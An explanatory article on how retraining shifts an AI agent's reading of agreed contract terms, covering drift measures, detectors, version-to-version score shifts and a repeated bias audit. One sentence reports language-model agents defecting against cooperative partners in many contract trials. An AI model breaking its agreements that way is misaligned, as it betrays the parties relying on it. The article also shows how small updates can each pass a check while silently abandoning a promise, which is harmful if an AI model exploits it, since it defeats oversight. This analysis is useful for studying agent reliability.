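# What happens to agreed terms when an AI party's concepts change after a model update

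## What is the problem when one party to an agreement is retrained?

An agreement sets out in words what its parties must do, and each party has to decide, case by case, what those words cover. This mostly works between people because their understanding of ordinary words tends to change slowly. It is less reliable with an AI agent (a program, built around a trained model, that acts for a person or organisation). Its developer can train the model further or replace it while the agreement is still running, and the new version may apply the same words to different cases. One party may then behave differently under the same agreement, even if both are acting in good faith. Deciding what the agreement then requires involves contract law and the philosophy of language as much as machine learning.

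Language-model agents already make and carry out agreements of this kind in experiments. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), pairs of agents bargained in plain English over a catering contract, then carried it out over simulated weeks with changing prices, spoiled stock and lost deliveries. The longer such a contract runs, the more likely a developer is to update one of the parties before it ends.

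### A promise about "high-risk" transactions

Agent A promises to send agent B every "high-risk" transaction for review. When they make the agreement, A's model flags 50 transactions in a batch of 1,000, and B would have picked the same 50. Some months later, A's developer retrains the model. The new version flags 40 of the same 1,000 transactions, including 30 that the old version flagged.

| | New version flags | New version does not flag | Total |
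|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Old version does not flag | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two versions agree on 970 of the 1,000 transactions, so a developer could truthfully report 97% agreement. But under the new version, the agreement no longer covers 20 of the 50 transactions (40%) that A had undertaken to escalate, and it covers 10 new ones.

The change rate is the share of the same cases that two versions of a model judge differently, here 3%. Machine-learning researchers call it predictive churn, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calculates it by dividing the number of examples on which the two models' predictions differ by the total number of examples. A model that is right 90% of the time and a successor that is right 91% of the time may differ on only 1% of cases, or on as many as 19% if they share no mistakes.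 In A's case, if all 40 new flags had fallen among the old 50, only 10 verdicts would differ; if none had, 90 would. The successor would then keep none of A's old obligations but still agree with the old version on 91% of transactions. Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a promise about rare cases will be kept, whatever measurements of real models show.

"High-risk" is an agreed term, a word or phrase whose application decides what a party must do. A party's reading is the rule it uses at a given time to decide whether the term applies to a case. A had one reading when it made the agreement (the signing-time reading) and has another after the update (the current reading). The extension of a term is the set of cases it applies to. Within the batch, the extension of "high-risk" is 50 transactions on the signing-time reading and 40 on the current one. Two different readings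 can share an extension for a while. For example, a rule based on the amount and a rule based on the destination country might pick out the same 50 payments in one batch and different payments in the next.

A uses its world model to predict its environment, for example which accounts will turn out to be fronts. Its ontology is the kinds of things and properties that the world model distinguishes, such as accounts, payments, amounts and countries. Retraining means any update that changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), from light fine-tuning to replacement by a successor. A model's reading of a term can also shift without retraining. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, independent model updates and differing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) as sources of divergence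 between agents that started from the same model.

Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a constraint on later conduct, in the form of a function that takes the whole course of events and returns 1 if those events satisfy the contract and 0 if they do not. They assume that the contract's words can be turned into one such function, but after the update, the words of A's promise produce two, one based on the current reading and one on the signing-time reading. If A escalates exactly the 40 transactions that its new version flags, the first function returns 1 and the second returns 0. B sees only that some escalations have stopped arriving, and has to consider that A may be breaking the agreement deliberately. In the catering trials, language-model agents defected against cooperative partners in between 16% and 90% of episodes.

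### Why a term shifts

Suppose B had only the monthly totals, 50 escalations in March and 40 in September. The total may have dropped because fewer dangerous payments passed through, with no change in A's reading. Running both versions of A on the same batch of transactions removes most of this doubt, but the two versions may have been trained on different information about those transactions. If the police exposed a front company in June, a version trained on data from July may flag an old payment to that company that its predecessor did not, even though both apply the same rule.

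Health researchers have dealt with the same confusion for decades, because they ask patients to rate themselves before and after treatment. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the back pain at 3. The back hurts as much as before, but the patient's idea of the worst pain imaginable has changed, which the field calls recalibration. Vanier and colleagues use the term "response shift" whenever a change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the scores. Similarly, after training on more spectacular frauds, A's new version might rate ordinary ones as less alarming than before.

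The community can also change its usage while neither party does anything. The UK Supreme Court considered such a case in *Lloyds TSB Foundation for Scotland v Lloyds Banking Group Plc* (2013). In 1997 a bank covenanted to pay a charity each year the greater of £38,920 and a small fraction of its "group profit before taxation", as shown in its audited accounts. At that time the law allowed only realised profits in a profit and loss account. From 2005 European rules changed what accountants included in that figure, requiring listed companies to enter in their group accounts the unrealised gain from buying a business for less than the value of its assets. After the bank's rescue of HBOS, a gain of this kind worth over £11 billion turned a loss of more than £10 billion in the 2009 accounts into a profit of more than £1 billion.

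Groups of agents can also change their own understanding of agreed terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "shared-understanding drift", in which agents that keep adapting to one another shift their working interpretation of a task away from what the person who set it intended. The drift involves no initial error and no point at which anyone decides to change the interpretation.

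In the running example, only A's reading has changed. Using the same batch of transactions isn't enough to establish this, because usage may also have changed elsewhere. Someone also has to ask B and other people in the trade to judge those transactions. If they still pick the original 50, only A has changed. If they now pick the 40 too, usage in the trade has changed and A has followed it. B and the rest of the trade may also disagree with each other. For example, retraining on recent text may have brought A into line with a change the trade made a year ago, while B, whose model nobody has updated, still uses the old reading.

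### Other cases, or no cases at all

A's new version still has a verdict on each of the 1,000 transactions, so the two sets of verdicts can be compared line by line. The problem would be worse if the old model judged single payments but the new one modeled only networks of accounts and the flows between them, so that risk belonged to a network and never to a payment. The promise to escalate each high-risk transaction would then concern a property that nothing in the new world model has. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, coined the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent's goal is stated in an ontology it has since replaced.

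Milder mismatches occur in practice. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that, in tests of an industrial multi-agent platform, nothing ensured that agents used the same version of their domain definitions. One agent could work from version 1 of a factory's station hierarchy while another worked from version 2. If an instruction names a station from version 1, that station may have no exact counterpart in version 2.

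A change rate measures only a shift in which cases a concept covers. If the new model lacks the concept, it will probably still answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a payment is high-risk, and the resulting percentage will mean very little. There is some reason to expect everyday concepts to survive retraining. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that people keep their values through upheavals in physics because those values concern high-level things, which do not depend on any particular account of atoms. "High-risk" is also a high-level term, so retraining will probably change which payments it covers more often than it removes the concept.

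### Four answers to what A now owes

One answer is that A owes what the term meant at signing, which is the escalation of all 50 transactions. The new version then falls short by 20, and its 10 extra escalations are outside the agreement. The case for this answer is that B agreed only to that promise. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a meaning that both parties attached to a term governs, and a court should put itself in their position at the time of contracting. The UK Supreme Court reasoned in much this way about the bank. It read "group profit before taxation" as realised profit, the sense intended in the deed, and awarded the charity £38,920 rather than the £3,543,333 it had claimed. With an AI party, the signing-time reading may have been lost with the old weights unless someone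 kept a pinned model (the old version, unchanged, so that it can be queried again) or anchor cases (a fixed set of cases with the judgements recorded at signing). This answer also preserves the old version's mistakes, including any that both parties would want to correct.

Alternatively, A owes the 40 that fit its current reading of the term. This is hard to accept without qualification, because a retrained A could then hardly break its promise by misjudging the term. Under the Restatement, a course of performance carries great weight if the other side knows about it and accepts it without objection, but one party's self-serving conduct carries none. So A could not establish its new reading just by acting on it.

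A new reading has a better claim when the whole community has come to share it. The charity made this kind of argument when it said the bank must pay on whatever profit line the accounts now show, and two of the five judges were at first inclined to agree. One of them, Lord Clarke, had thought that parties to a deed meant to last many years must have expected accounting standards to change. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, likewise accepted the new sense of an old formula once the general understanding had completely changed. He thought the obligation was hard to determine while part of the community still held to the strict sense, which is the usual situation.

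Some contracts between agents rely on a model's current reading of the terms, with no argument for doing so. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests one such design on a board game. The negotiation stays in plain language, and a judge model rereads it every turn to decide whether the proposed move falls under the deal. If the judge is replaced halfway through, the same conversation may cover different moves.

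A third possibility is that A owes whatever is true of the thing the word refers to. "High-risk" then picks out the transactions that carry the danger the parties had in mind, and both readings are attempts to identify them. If investigators later established that there were 45 such transactions in the batch, A owed 45 escalations, whichever version was running. Retraining would have changed how well A could keep its promise, but not what it had promised. This view requires a fact about which transactions the term covers. There clearly is one for "counterfeit". It is less clear for "high-risk", since a risky payment may turn out harmless, and someone has to say how much danger counts as high. Schoenegger and colleagues define the meaning of a term for an agent by the events that prompt its assent and those that prompt its dissent. On that definition, there is no fact beyond the two agents'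 verdicts for either of them to be right or wrong about.

Finally, A may owe whatever a procedure for change decides. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system in which software blocks any agent's action that lacks a machine-checked proof of compliance with the contract. Some clauses need a judgement that no formula supplies, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a particular prompt, which is fixed at signing and whose verdict counts as the truth. In the paper's example, a travel agent's software requests a better rating for a hotel that scored 5 out of 10 and gets the recorded 5 again. The contract can also state when new evidence permits a second look. If an expert decided what "high-risk" covers, retraining A would not matter, because A would no longer make that judgement.

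The difficulty is then choosing the expert, which may miss what the parties meant or be misled by a description written to please it. Ciliberto and colleagues say that this needs evaluation beyond checking proofs. A procedure can also require the parties to renegotiate, but that protects them only if they notice that a term's meaning has changed. In 1993 the bank and the charity amended their deed after a new reporting standard moved profits from the sale of businesses into the ordinary profit line. They did not amend it after the 2005 change, because neither foresaw the problem until the HBOS purchase had caused it.

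### How this differs from a misunderstanding at signing

Schoenegger and colleagues open with a case that resembles the running example. A policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases", meaning any concern at all, and the execution agent takes the phrase to mean severe cases only. Both believe they are enforcing the same policy. Their readings may have differed from the start, as the parties' readings did in an 1864 English case about a sale of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were making the voyage. The buyer meant the one leaving in October, and the seller meant the one leaving in December. The court found no binding contract. *Effect of Misunderstanding* (1966) quotes a similar American rule that there is no mutual assent where the parties attach materially different meanings and neither knows, or has reason to know,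 the other's. If just one of them knew of the difference, or had reason to, the Restatement adopts the other party's meaning.

These rules all depend on what the parties meant and knew when they made the agreement. A and B meant the same thing then, since both would have picked the same 50 transactions, so their agreement is valid and there is no reason to dissolve it for lack of assent. Asking which of them should have known better at signing doesn't help either, because there was no mismatch to know about yet. A's side gains an advantage in knowledge later, because its developer chooses when to retrain and can compare the versions, while B sees only that there are fewer escalations.

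In practice, drift is harder to tell from an old misunderstanding than it is in the example. A and B can agree on 1,000 transactions and still read the term differently, and an update may expose that difference. Perhaps the old A would have counted some later kind of payment as high-risk, B never would have, and the first batch contained no such payment. If the retrained A leaves those payments out, its reading has moved closer to B's, and holding it to its reading at signing would enforce something B never understood the promise to include. To tell the two situations apart, the parties need a record of how both of them judged at signing, and most agreements leave none.

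## What kinds of drift are there, and which of them break a promise?

Since the 1980s, machine-learning researchers have studied what happens when a model stays in use while the data around it change. They call this concept drift, a term that Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits to Schlimmer and Granger (1986). The field's categories help to separate changes that make A's promise harder to keep from changes that alter what A promised. Applying them to A takes some care, because this literature mostly deals with a fixed model in a changing world, and A itself has changed since it made the promise.

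### Where the change occurs

Let X stand for everything a model can observe about a case, such as a payment's amount, its destination and the age of the receiving account. Let Y be the correct label, here "high-risk" or "not high-risk". The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) describes the mix of payments, and P(Y | X) is the probability that a payment with given features is high-risk. P(Y) is the overall share of high-risk payments, and P(X | Y) describes what payments with each label look like. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define concept drift as a change in P(X, Y) between two times and sort it by the factor that changes:

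- Virtual drift, or covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- Real drift: P(Y | X) changes.
- Label shift, or prior-probability shift: P(Y) changes.

These categories overlap, since a change in one factor forces a change in at least one other. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 transactions go to newly opened accounts, and 41 of those are high-risk, against 9 of the other 900. The next month, 200 of the 1,000 go to new accounts, and the proportion that is high-risk in each group stays the same. The batch now contains 82 + 8 = 90 high-risk transactions instead of 50. This is virtual drift, and it has also raised P(Y) from 5% to 9%. A now has to escalate 90 transactions and B has to review them. That may well be a reason to renegotiate the price, but the promise still covers the same sort of payment.

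Real drift is the closest category to a change of meaning, but it is broader. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts illness from symptoms, where the drift could come from a new strain of the illness or an update in medical knowledge. Both would change P(Y | X), although a new strain changes who is ill and an update may only change whom doctors describe as ill.

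Even a rise in the share of payments that are high-risk can produce real drift. Suppose payments split into several small transfers make up 40% of high-risk payments and 2% of the rest. If 5% of all payments are high-risk, a split payment has a 51% chance of being high-risk. If the overall share doubles to 10% and everything else stays the same, that chance rises to 69%. The meaning of "high-risk" hasn't changed, so a retrained A that flags more split payments is keeping its promise, and without retraining A might start to break it.

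In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) divide drift more usefully for this purpose, by what has changed in the process that generates the data. In one of their examples, sicker patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the severity of the disease changes, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. They call this confounder drift. In target drift, the rule that produces the label from its direct causes changes. Target drift is the kind that alters the promise, and a change of reading is target drift in A's own verdicts, because the new version judges the same facts of the payment differently.

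Žliobaitė argues that the distinction between real and virtual drift isn't essential in practice. That is reasonable for someone who only wants accurate predictions and will adapt the model in either case. But the distinction matters for a promise, because one kind of change makes the promise harder to keep and another changes what counts as keeping it.

### How the change unfolds

Researchers also classify drift by its pattern over time. The examples in the table come from Žliobaitė, who describes a newspaper reader called Kate, and from Khan and Sadaoui, who describe payment fraud. The last column applies each pattern to A.

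| Pattern | What happens | Example | A's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One distribution replaces another at a single moment | Kate has to write about meat prices in New Zealand and starts reading about them | The developer swaps the model overnight |
| Gradual | Old and new alternate, and the new one becomes more common | Kate reads more and more property news as she thinks about buying a flat | The developer sends a growing share of transactions to the new version |
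| Incremental | The change passes through many small steps | Fraudsters move from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots | The developer fine-tunes the model every month |
| Recurring | An earlier distribution returns | Kate looks up racing drivers again after a race | The developer withdraws an update and restores the old version |

During a gradual rollout, two identical payments on the same day may get different verdicts, depending on which version handles each one. Incremental drift is the hardest to notice, because each step differs so little from the one before.

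### Who supplies the correct label

All of this assumes that Y comes from outside the model. In Žliobaitė's framework, the true label becomes available after each prediction. This works for a model that forecasts whether the price of electricity will rise, because the actual price is soon known. After A judges a payment, no later event shows whether the judgment was correct. If each version of A also supplies its own labels, its verdicts match them by construction, and the measured error is zero both before and after the update.

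B's reviewers could supply independent labels, but only for the payments that reach them. They would see the 40 that the new version escalates and might object to the 10 new ones, but they would not see the 20 that A no longer escalates.

One way around this is to compare the two versions with each other instead of with the truth. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed language-model systems, give a formula that matches the change rate:

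D(t, t+1) = Pr [ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ], with x drawn from 𝒟

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for case x, such as answering, abstaining or escalating, and 𝒟 is the distribution of cases. The formula doesn't use correct labels. Abbas and colleagues use the rate to find cases that somebody should inspect. They don't treat a nonzero value as a failure, since an update may improve some outcomes. The rate doesn't count changes within an outcome, so it stays at zero if A escalates the same payment but gives B a different reason.

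*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) explains that the change rate cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. The earlier limit of 19% is that sum for models that are wrong 10% and 9% of the time.

The rate also depends on 𝒟. A's two versions differ on 3% of the batch, but on half of the 60 transactions that at least one of them flags. If payments like those 60 become more common, the change rate rises even if both versions stay the same. Two measurements are therefore comparable only if they use the same cases.

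### Detecting drift from errors

Most drift detectors track a model's error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), processes labelled cases one at a time:

1. After i cases, compute p, the share that the model got wrong, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Store the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ.
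3. Issue a warning when p + s reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ.
4. Declare drift when p + s reaches pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ, and train a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose trusted reviewers label every transaction and find A wrong on 50 of the first 1,000. Then p is 0.05 and s is about 0.007, so the warning threshold is 0.064 and the drift threshold is 0.071. If A's error rate then doubles to 10%, the average climbs slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 transactions. The warning comes after roughly 160 more transactions and the drift signal after about 400.

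ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, uses only a window of recent errors. After each new case it splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their average error. In Khan and Sadaoui's account, it signals drift when the difference exceeds

ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) )

where m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, |W| is the length of the whole window and δ is a confidence setting. A smaller δ gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. With 500 cases in each part and δ = 0.002, the error rate has to move by more than ten percentage points. Measured against its signing-time reading, A's update raised its error by only three points. By this formula, ADWIN would need at least 10,000 or so labelled transactions on each side of the update to notice.

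The trouble is partly that high-risk payments are rare. Bayram and colleagues describe a variant of DDM that tracks recall on the rare class, which is the share of rare cases the model catches. On the signing-time labels, the new A is still 97% accurate, but its recall has fallen from 100% to 60%. A recall detector would react much sooner, although Bayram and colleagues note that this variant raises many false alarms when the drift affects the common class.

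Each of these methods needs someone other than A to say which verdicts were errors. B could instead run ADWIN on the record of which payments A escalated, which needs no labels. A fall in the escalation rate from 5% to 4% might then set off an alarm, but B would know no more about the cause than it did from the monthly totals. If A escalated 50 different payments instead of the original 50, there would be no alarm.

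### How well detectors work

The original DDM tests were encouraging. In one artificial dataset, the positive cases are at first small red objects, then anything green or circular, then anything medium or large. A decision tree finished with an error rate of 26.5% without the detector and 1.6% with it. These changes of concept are about as clean as they can be, since they are abrupt, complete and free of noise.

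Results on real data are much weaker. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted a change at a random known point, 50 times for each dataset and type of drift. One type, the label swap, gives every case in one class the label of another without changing its features. It is the nearest equivalent to a changed reading, except that the labels change instead of the model.

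Each detector was scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right (precision) with the share of drifts caught (recall) and is 1 for a perfect detector. On abrupt label swaps the best detector, SEED, scored 0.37, ADWIN 0.16 and DDM 0.09. On gradual swaps DDM caught 78% of the drifts, but only 6% of its alarms were right. A detector that monitors only the features scored 0.98 when the features were scrambled and 0 when the labels were swapped. These conditions were also easier than B's would be, because the correct label arrived immediately after every prediction.

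Khan and Sadaoui's tests suggest that the choice of detector often matters little. On artificial data with abrupt drift, six window-based detectors paired with the same type of decision tree all scored an AUC of 0.60 or 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. An adaptive random forest, which keeps replacing its weaker trees as labelled data arrive, reached 0.94. Constant adaptation works well for predicting current labels, but it is a poor remedy for A because the model will follow the latest labels even when they depart from the signing-time reading.

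A's developer doesn't need a drift detector, since it made the change. B has more use for one but has fewer labels. If the developer retrains A every month, a drift alarm isn't very informative anyway. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) makes this point about data that drift continually, where a working detector should always report drift, and recommends measuring the size of the change instead.

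### Ten small updates

Suppose A's developer accepts an update only if the new version's verdicts differ from the previous version's on at most 2% of a fixed batch of 1,000 transactions. Ten updates each change 10 verdicts, or 1% (an illustrative figure), so all ten pass. Each update drops 5 of the original flags and adds 5 new ones, and no update reverses an earlier change.

| After update | Differs from previous version | Differs from signing-time version | Original flags kept | Total flags |
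|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 35 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0 | 50 |

After the tenth update, A escalates none of the transactions it originally promised to escalate. B has still received 50 escalations from the batch after each update, and the developer has recorded ten passed checks.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) distinguishes the magnitude of a drift, the distance between its start and end, from its path length, the sum of the steps between them. The path length is never smaller than the magnitude and can be much larger. If ten updates each change 10 of 1,000 verdicts, the path length is 10%, but the magnitude can be anything from 0 to 10%. If each update changed 10 verdicts at random, the last version would differ from the first on about 9% of them, because few changes would be reversed. If the 10 were always drawn at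 random from the same 100 borderline transactions, the two versions would differ on about 4.5%. Checks between successive versions can't distinguish these cases, because each check finds a 1% change in both.

A developer could tighten the limit for each update to 0.2%, which would guarantee a total of at most 2% after ten updates. On a batch of 1,000, that allows two changed verdicts per update, and the guarantee would no longer hold after the eleventh update. It is simpler to compare each new version with the signing-time reading, using D(0, t) instead of D(t−1, t). Under the same 2% limit, the third update would then fail.

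That comparison needs the verdicts recorded at signing. After two years of virtual drift, the fixed batch of 1,000 transactions may also contain few of the kinds of payment that A now handles. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as a persistent one. Anchor cases can't show how the old A would have judged a payment that didn't exist at signing, so a pinned model has to supply the signing-time reading for the fresh set.

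## How much do language models change their judgements from one version to the next?

The 3% change rate in A's case and the ten updates of 1% each were made-up figures. Measured rates for real models are usually higher, though they depend heavily on the task and on which two versions are compared.

### Essay scores across five updates

Grading essays is like applying a term such as "high-risk", because the grader has a written standard but still needs judgement to decide each case. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 977 practice essays by Brazilian students preparing for ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. ENEM essays earn up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. Every model scored every essay three times under the same rubric. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the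 data.

The 12 models included five pairs of an older and a newer version. Sunkavalli compared their severity, which is how far a grader's average score is above or below the human average for the same essays.

| Update | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 (Anthropic) | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 (Anthropic) | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
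| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (Anthropic) | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

To test whether these shifts could be due to chance, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences at random and recorded the largest average shift in any pair each time. All five real shifts were larger than at least 99% of these chance results. Randomness in the models' word choice doesn't explain the shifts either, because turning it off moved a model's average by at most 9 points.

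The correlations barely changed, since correlation measures only how similarly two graders rank essays. A student whose essay got 650 from Sonnet 4.5 could expect about 520 from Sonnet 4.6, which would fail if the pass mark were 600. Sonnet became 45 points more lenient in one update and 133 points harsher in the next, so the path length (total change) is 178 points and the magnitude (net change) is 88.

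Agreement between model and human scores changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay flat while severity changed. Agreement was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps in score more than small ones, and it fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Someone who tracked kappa would have noticed most of the updates, but not how far the scores had moved or in which direction.

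### What a monitor of 20 essays can catch

Sunkavalli tested a remedy that involves keeping a fixed set of anchor essays, scoring them with both versions and running a paired t-test on the differences. Pairing helps because a weak essay is weak for both versions, so differences in quality between essays largely cancel out. In repeated draws of 20 essays from the data, the test detected each of four shifts at least 86% of the time and gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases where nothing had changed. The fifth shift, the 19-point one between the two Opus versions, took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

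The standard error of an average difference is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of essays. In these pairs s ranged from 47 to 104 points. If s is 47, the standard error is about 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100. A 19-point shift is therefore less than two standard errors with 20 essays and about four with 100. The monitor and the recalibration tests were not in the registered plan, so they are weaker evidence than the shifts.

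B could not copy this monitor directly, because every essay gets a score that carries information about severity, whereas A gives each transaction only a yes or no, and 95% get a no. Twenty transactions drawn at random from the batch would have only a 46% chance of including any of the 30 changed verdicts. Twenty drawn from the 50 that A originally flagged would include about eight whose flags were dropped. A could instead report a risk score for each transaction, and B could then run the same test as for the essays.

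Once a monitor finds a shift, the obvious correction is to add back the average difference. Sunkavalli estimated this offset for each model from essays that humans had also scored. The correction worked well for average scores. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average score would fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points either way in 95% of simulated deployments.

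The correction did much less for individual essays. With 100 anchor essays, the typical gap between a model's score and the human score (the root-mean-square error) fell from 191 points to 160. More elaborate corrections reduced it to 154 at best. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite's uncorrected scores put 57% of essays on the wrong side, and nearly all of those should have passed. After the correction, 26% were still on the wrong side, with 10% wrongly failing and 16% wrongly passing.

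The remaining error comes from models ranking individual essays differently from humans and from each other, which adding a constant cannot fix. On two of four sets of English essays, the models were also relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, so the right offset depends on the essay. A could make the equivalent repair by lowering its threshold until it flags 50 transactions again. B would get as many escalations as before, but some would be for different payments.

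### Right answers that turn wrong

Average scores can hide changes in individual verdicts that cancel out. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted such changes directly, on questions with known answers. They call it a negative flip when the old version answers correctly and the new one does not. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

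NFR = Pr[ new version wrong | old version right ]

The measurements cover five updates of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download): Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. Each model always chose its most probable next word, so the flips in judgement do not come from random sampling. The ranges below are across these five updates.

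| Benchmark | Negative flip rate | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 24.7% to 29.3% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 29.4% to 47.2% | +1.1 to +7.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 2.6% to 23.6% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5.2% to 55.2% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10.4% to 25.4% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
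| MBPP (short programs) | 10.1% to 14.0% | +2.2 to +15.0 |

Mistral had the highest rate on MATH, where the new version missed 248 of the 449 questions the old version had answered correctly, although overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3 answered 951 of 3,000 questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 missed 277 of those. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, or about 18 questions, so Llama 3.1 must have correctly answered about 259 questions that Llama 3 had missed. Roughly 18% of the answers therefore changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The share of all answers that changed is higher, because it also includes changes from one wrong option to another.

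These models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several were weak at the tasks. A current frontier model gets most of these questions right, so fewer of its answers are likely to flip between versions. The rates are a poor guide to how often a strong model would change its answers to easy questions. They may be a better guide to how consistently it would apply terms such as "high-risk", where many cases are borderline.

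There is no set of correct answers to check A's promise against, but A's reading at signing can serve as one. The old version of A is then right by definition, so every changed judgement counts as a negative flip (a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), and the negative flip rate equals the change rate.

Sheng and Lu also tested whether any signal available at the time of answering could identify the flips. They scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some signals worked on some tasks, but none worked everywhere. The new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but on HumanEval it scored anywhere from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the update. On competition maths and code, it often helped to add a measure of how much the two versions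 differed in the probability they gave the same generated text. Combining several such measures rarely beat the best single one.

They hypothesize that a multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, so the model's confidence in that choice carries most of the information, whereas a model can write a program fluently and confidently throughout and still fail a test because of one line. The old version's low confidence also identified the flips fairly well on multiple choice but only about as well as chance on much of the code, so the flips were not simply the questions it had found hard.

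Even the good results depend on already knowing which answers the old version got right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This gave a clear net gain in one of three trials, 1.8 points on HumanEval, and they had picked the signals after seeing the results. So B can't rely on the new A's confidence to find the payments A no longer escalates. B could find them by running the old version on the same payments, if that version is still available.

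### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long a result about a rented model stays true. The models played a venture investor. Each received a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. By the second round, three of the original four models were no longer available.

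| Model in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the provider's policy states | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
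| DeepSeek-V3.1 (through the host Together AI) | The host withdrew it from on-demand service on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | A removal date only |

The direction of one bias stayed the same. In all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers, the models gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to otherwise identical founders from less prestigious universities. In October 2026 Facchini added five pitches from other industries, and this premium was positive and statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

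Facchini measures the bias by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. For GPT-4.1, d fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, although the dated model name and the prompt stayed the same. A further run five weeks later gave 0.38. A premium for French names, 0.30 in 2025, had disappeared by 2026. Together, the nine effects Facchini tracked changed by more than would be expected by chance (p = 0.005). The evidence for any single effect is weaker because the founders had only 36 names between them, and none of the nine changes was significant on its own once the test allowed for that.

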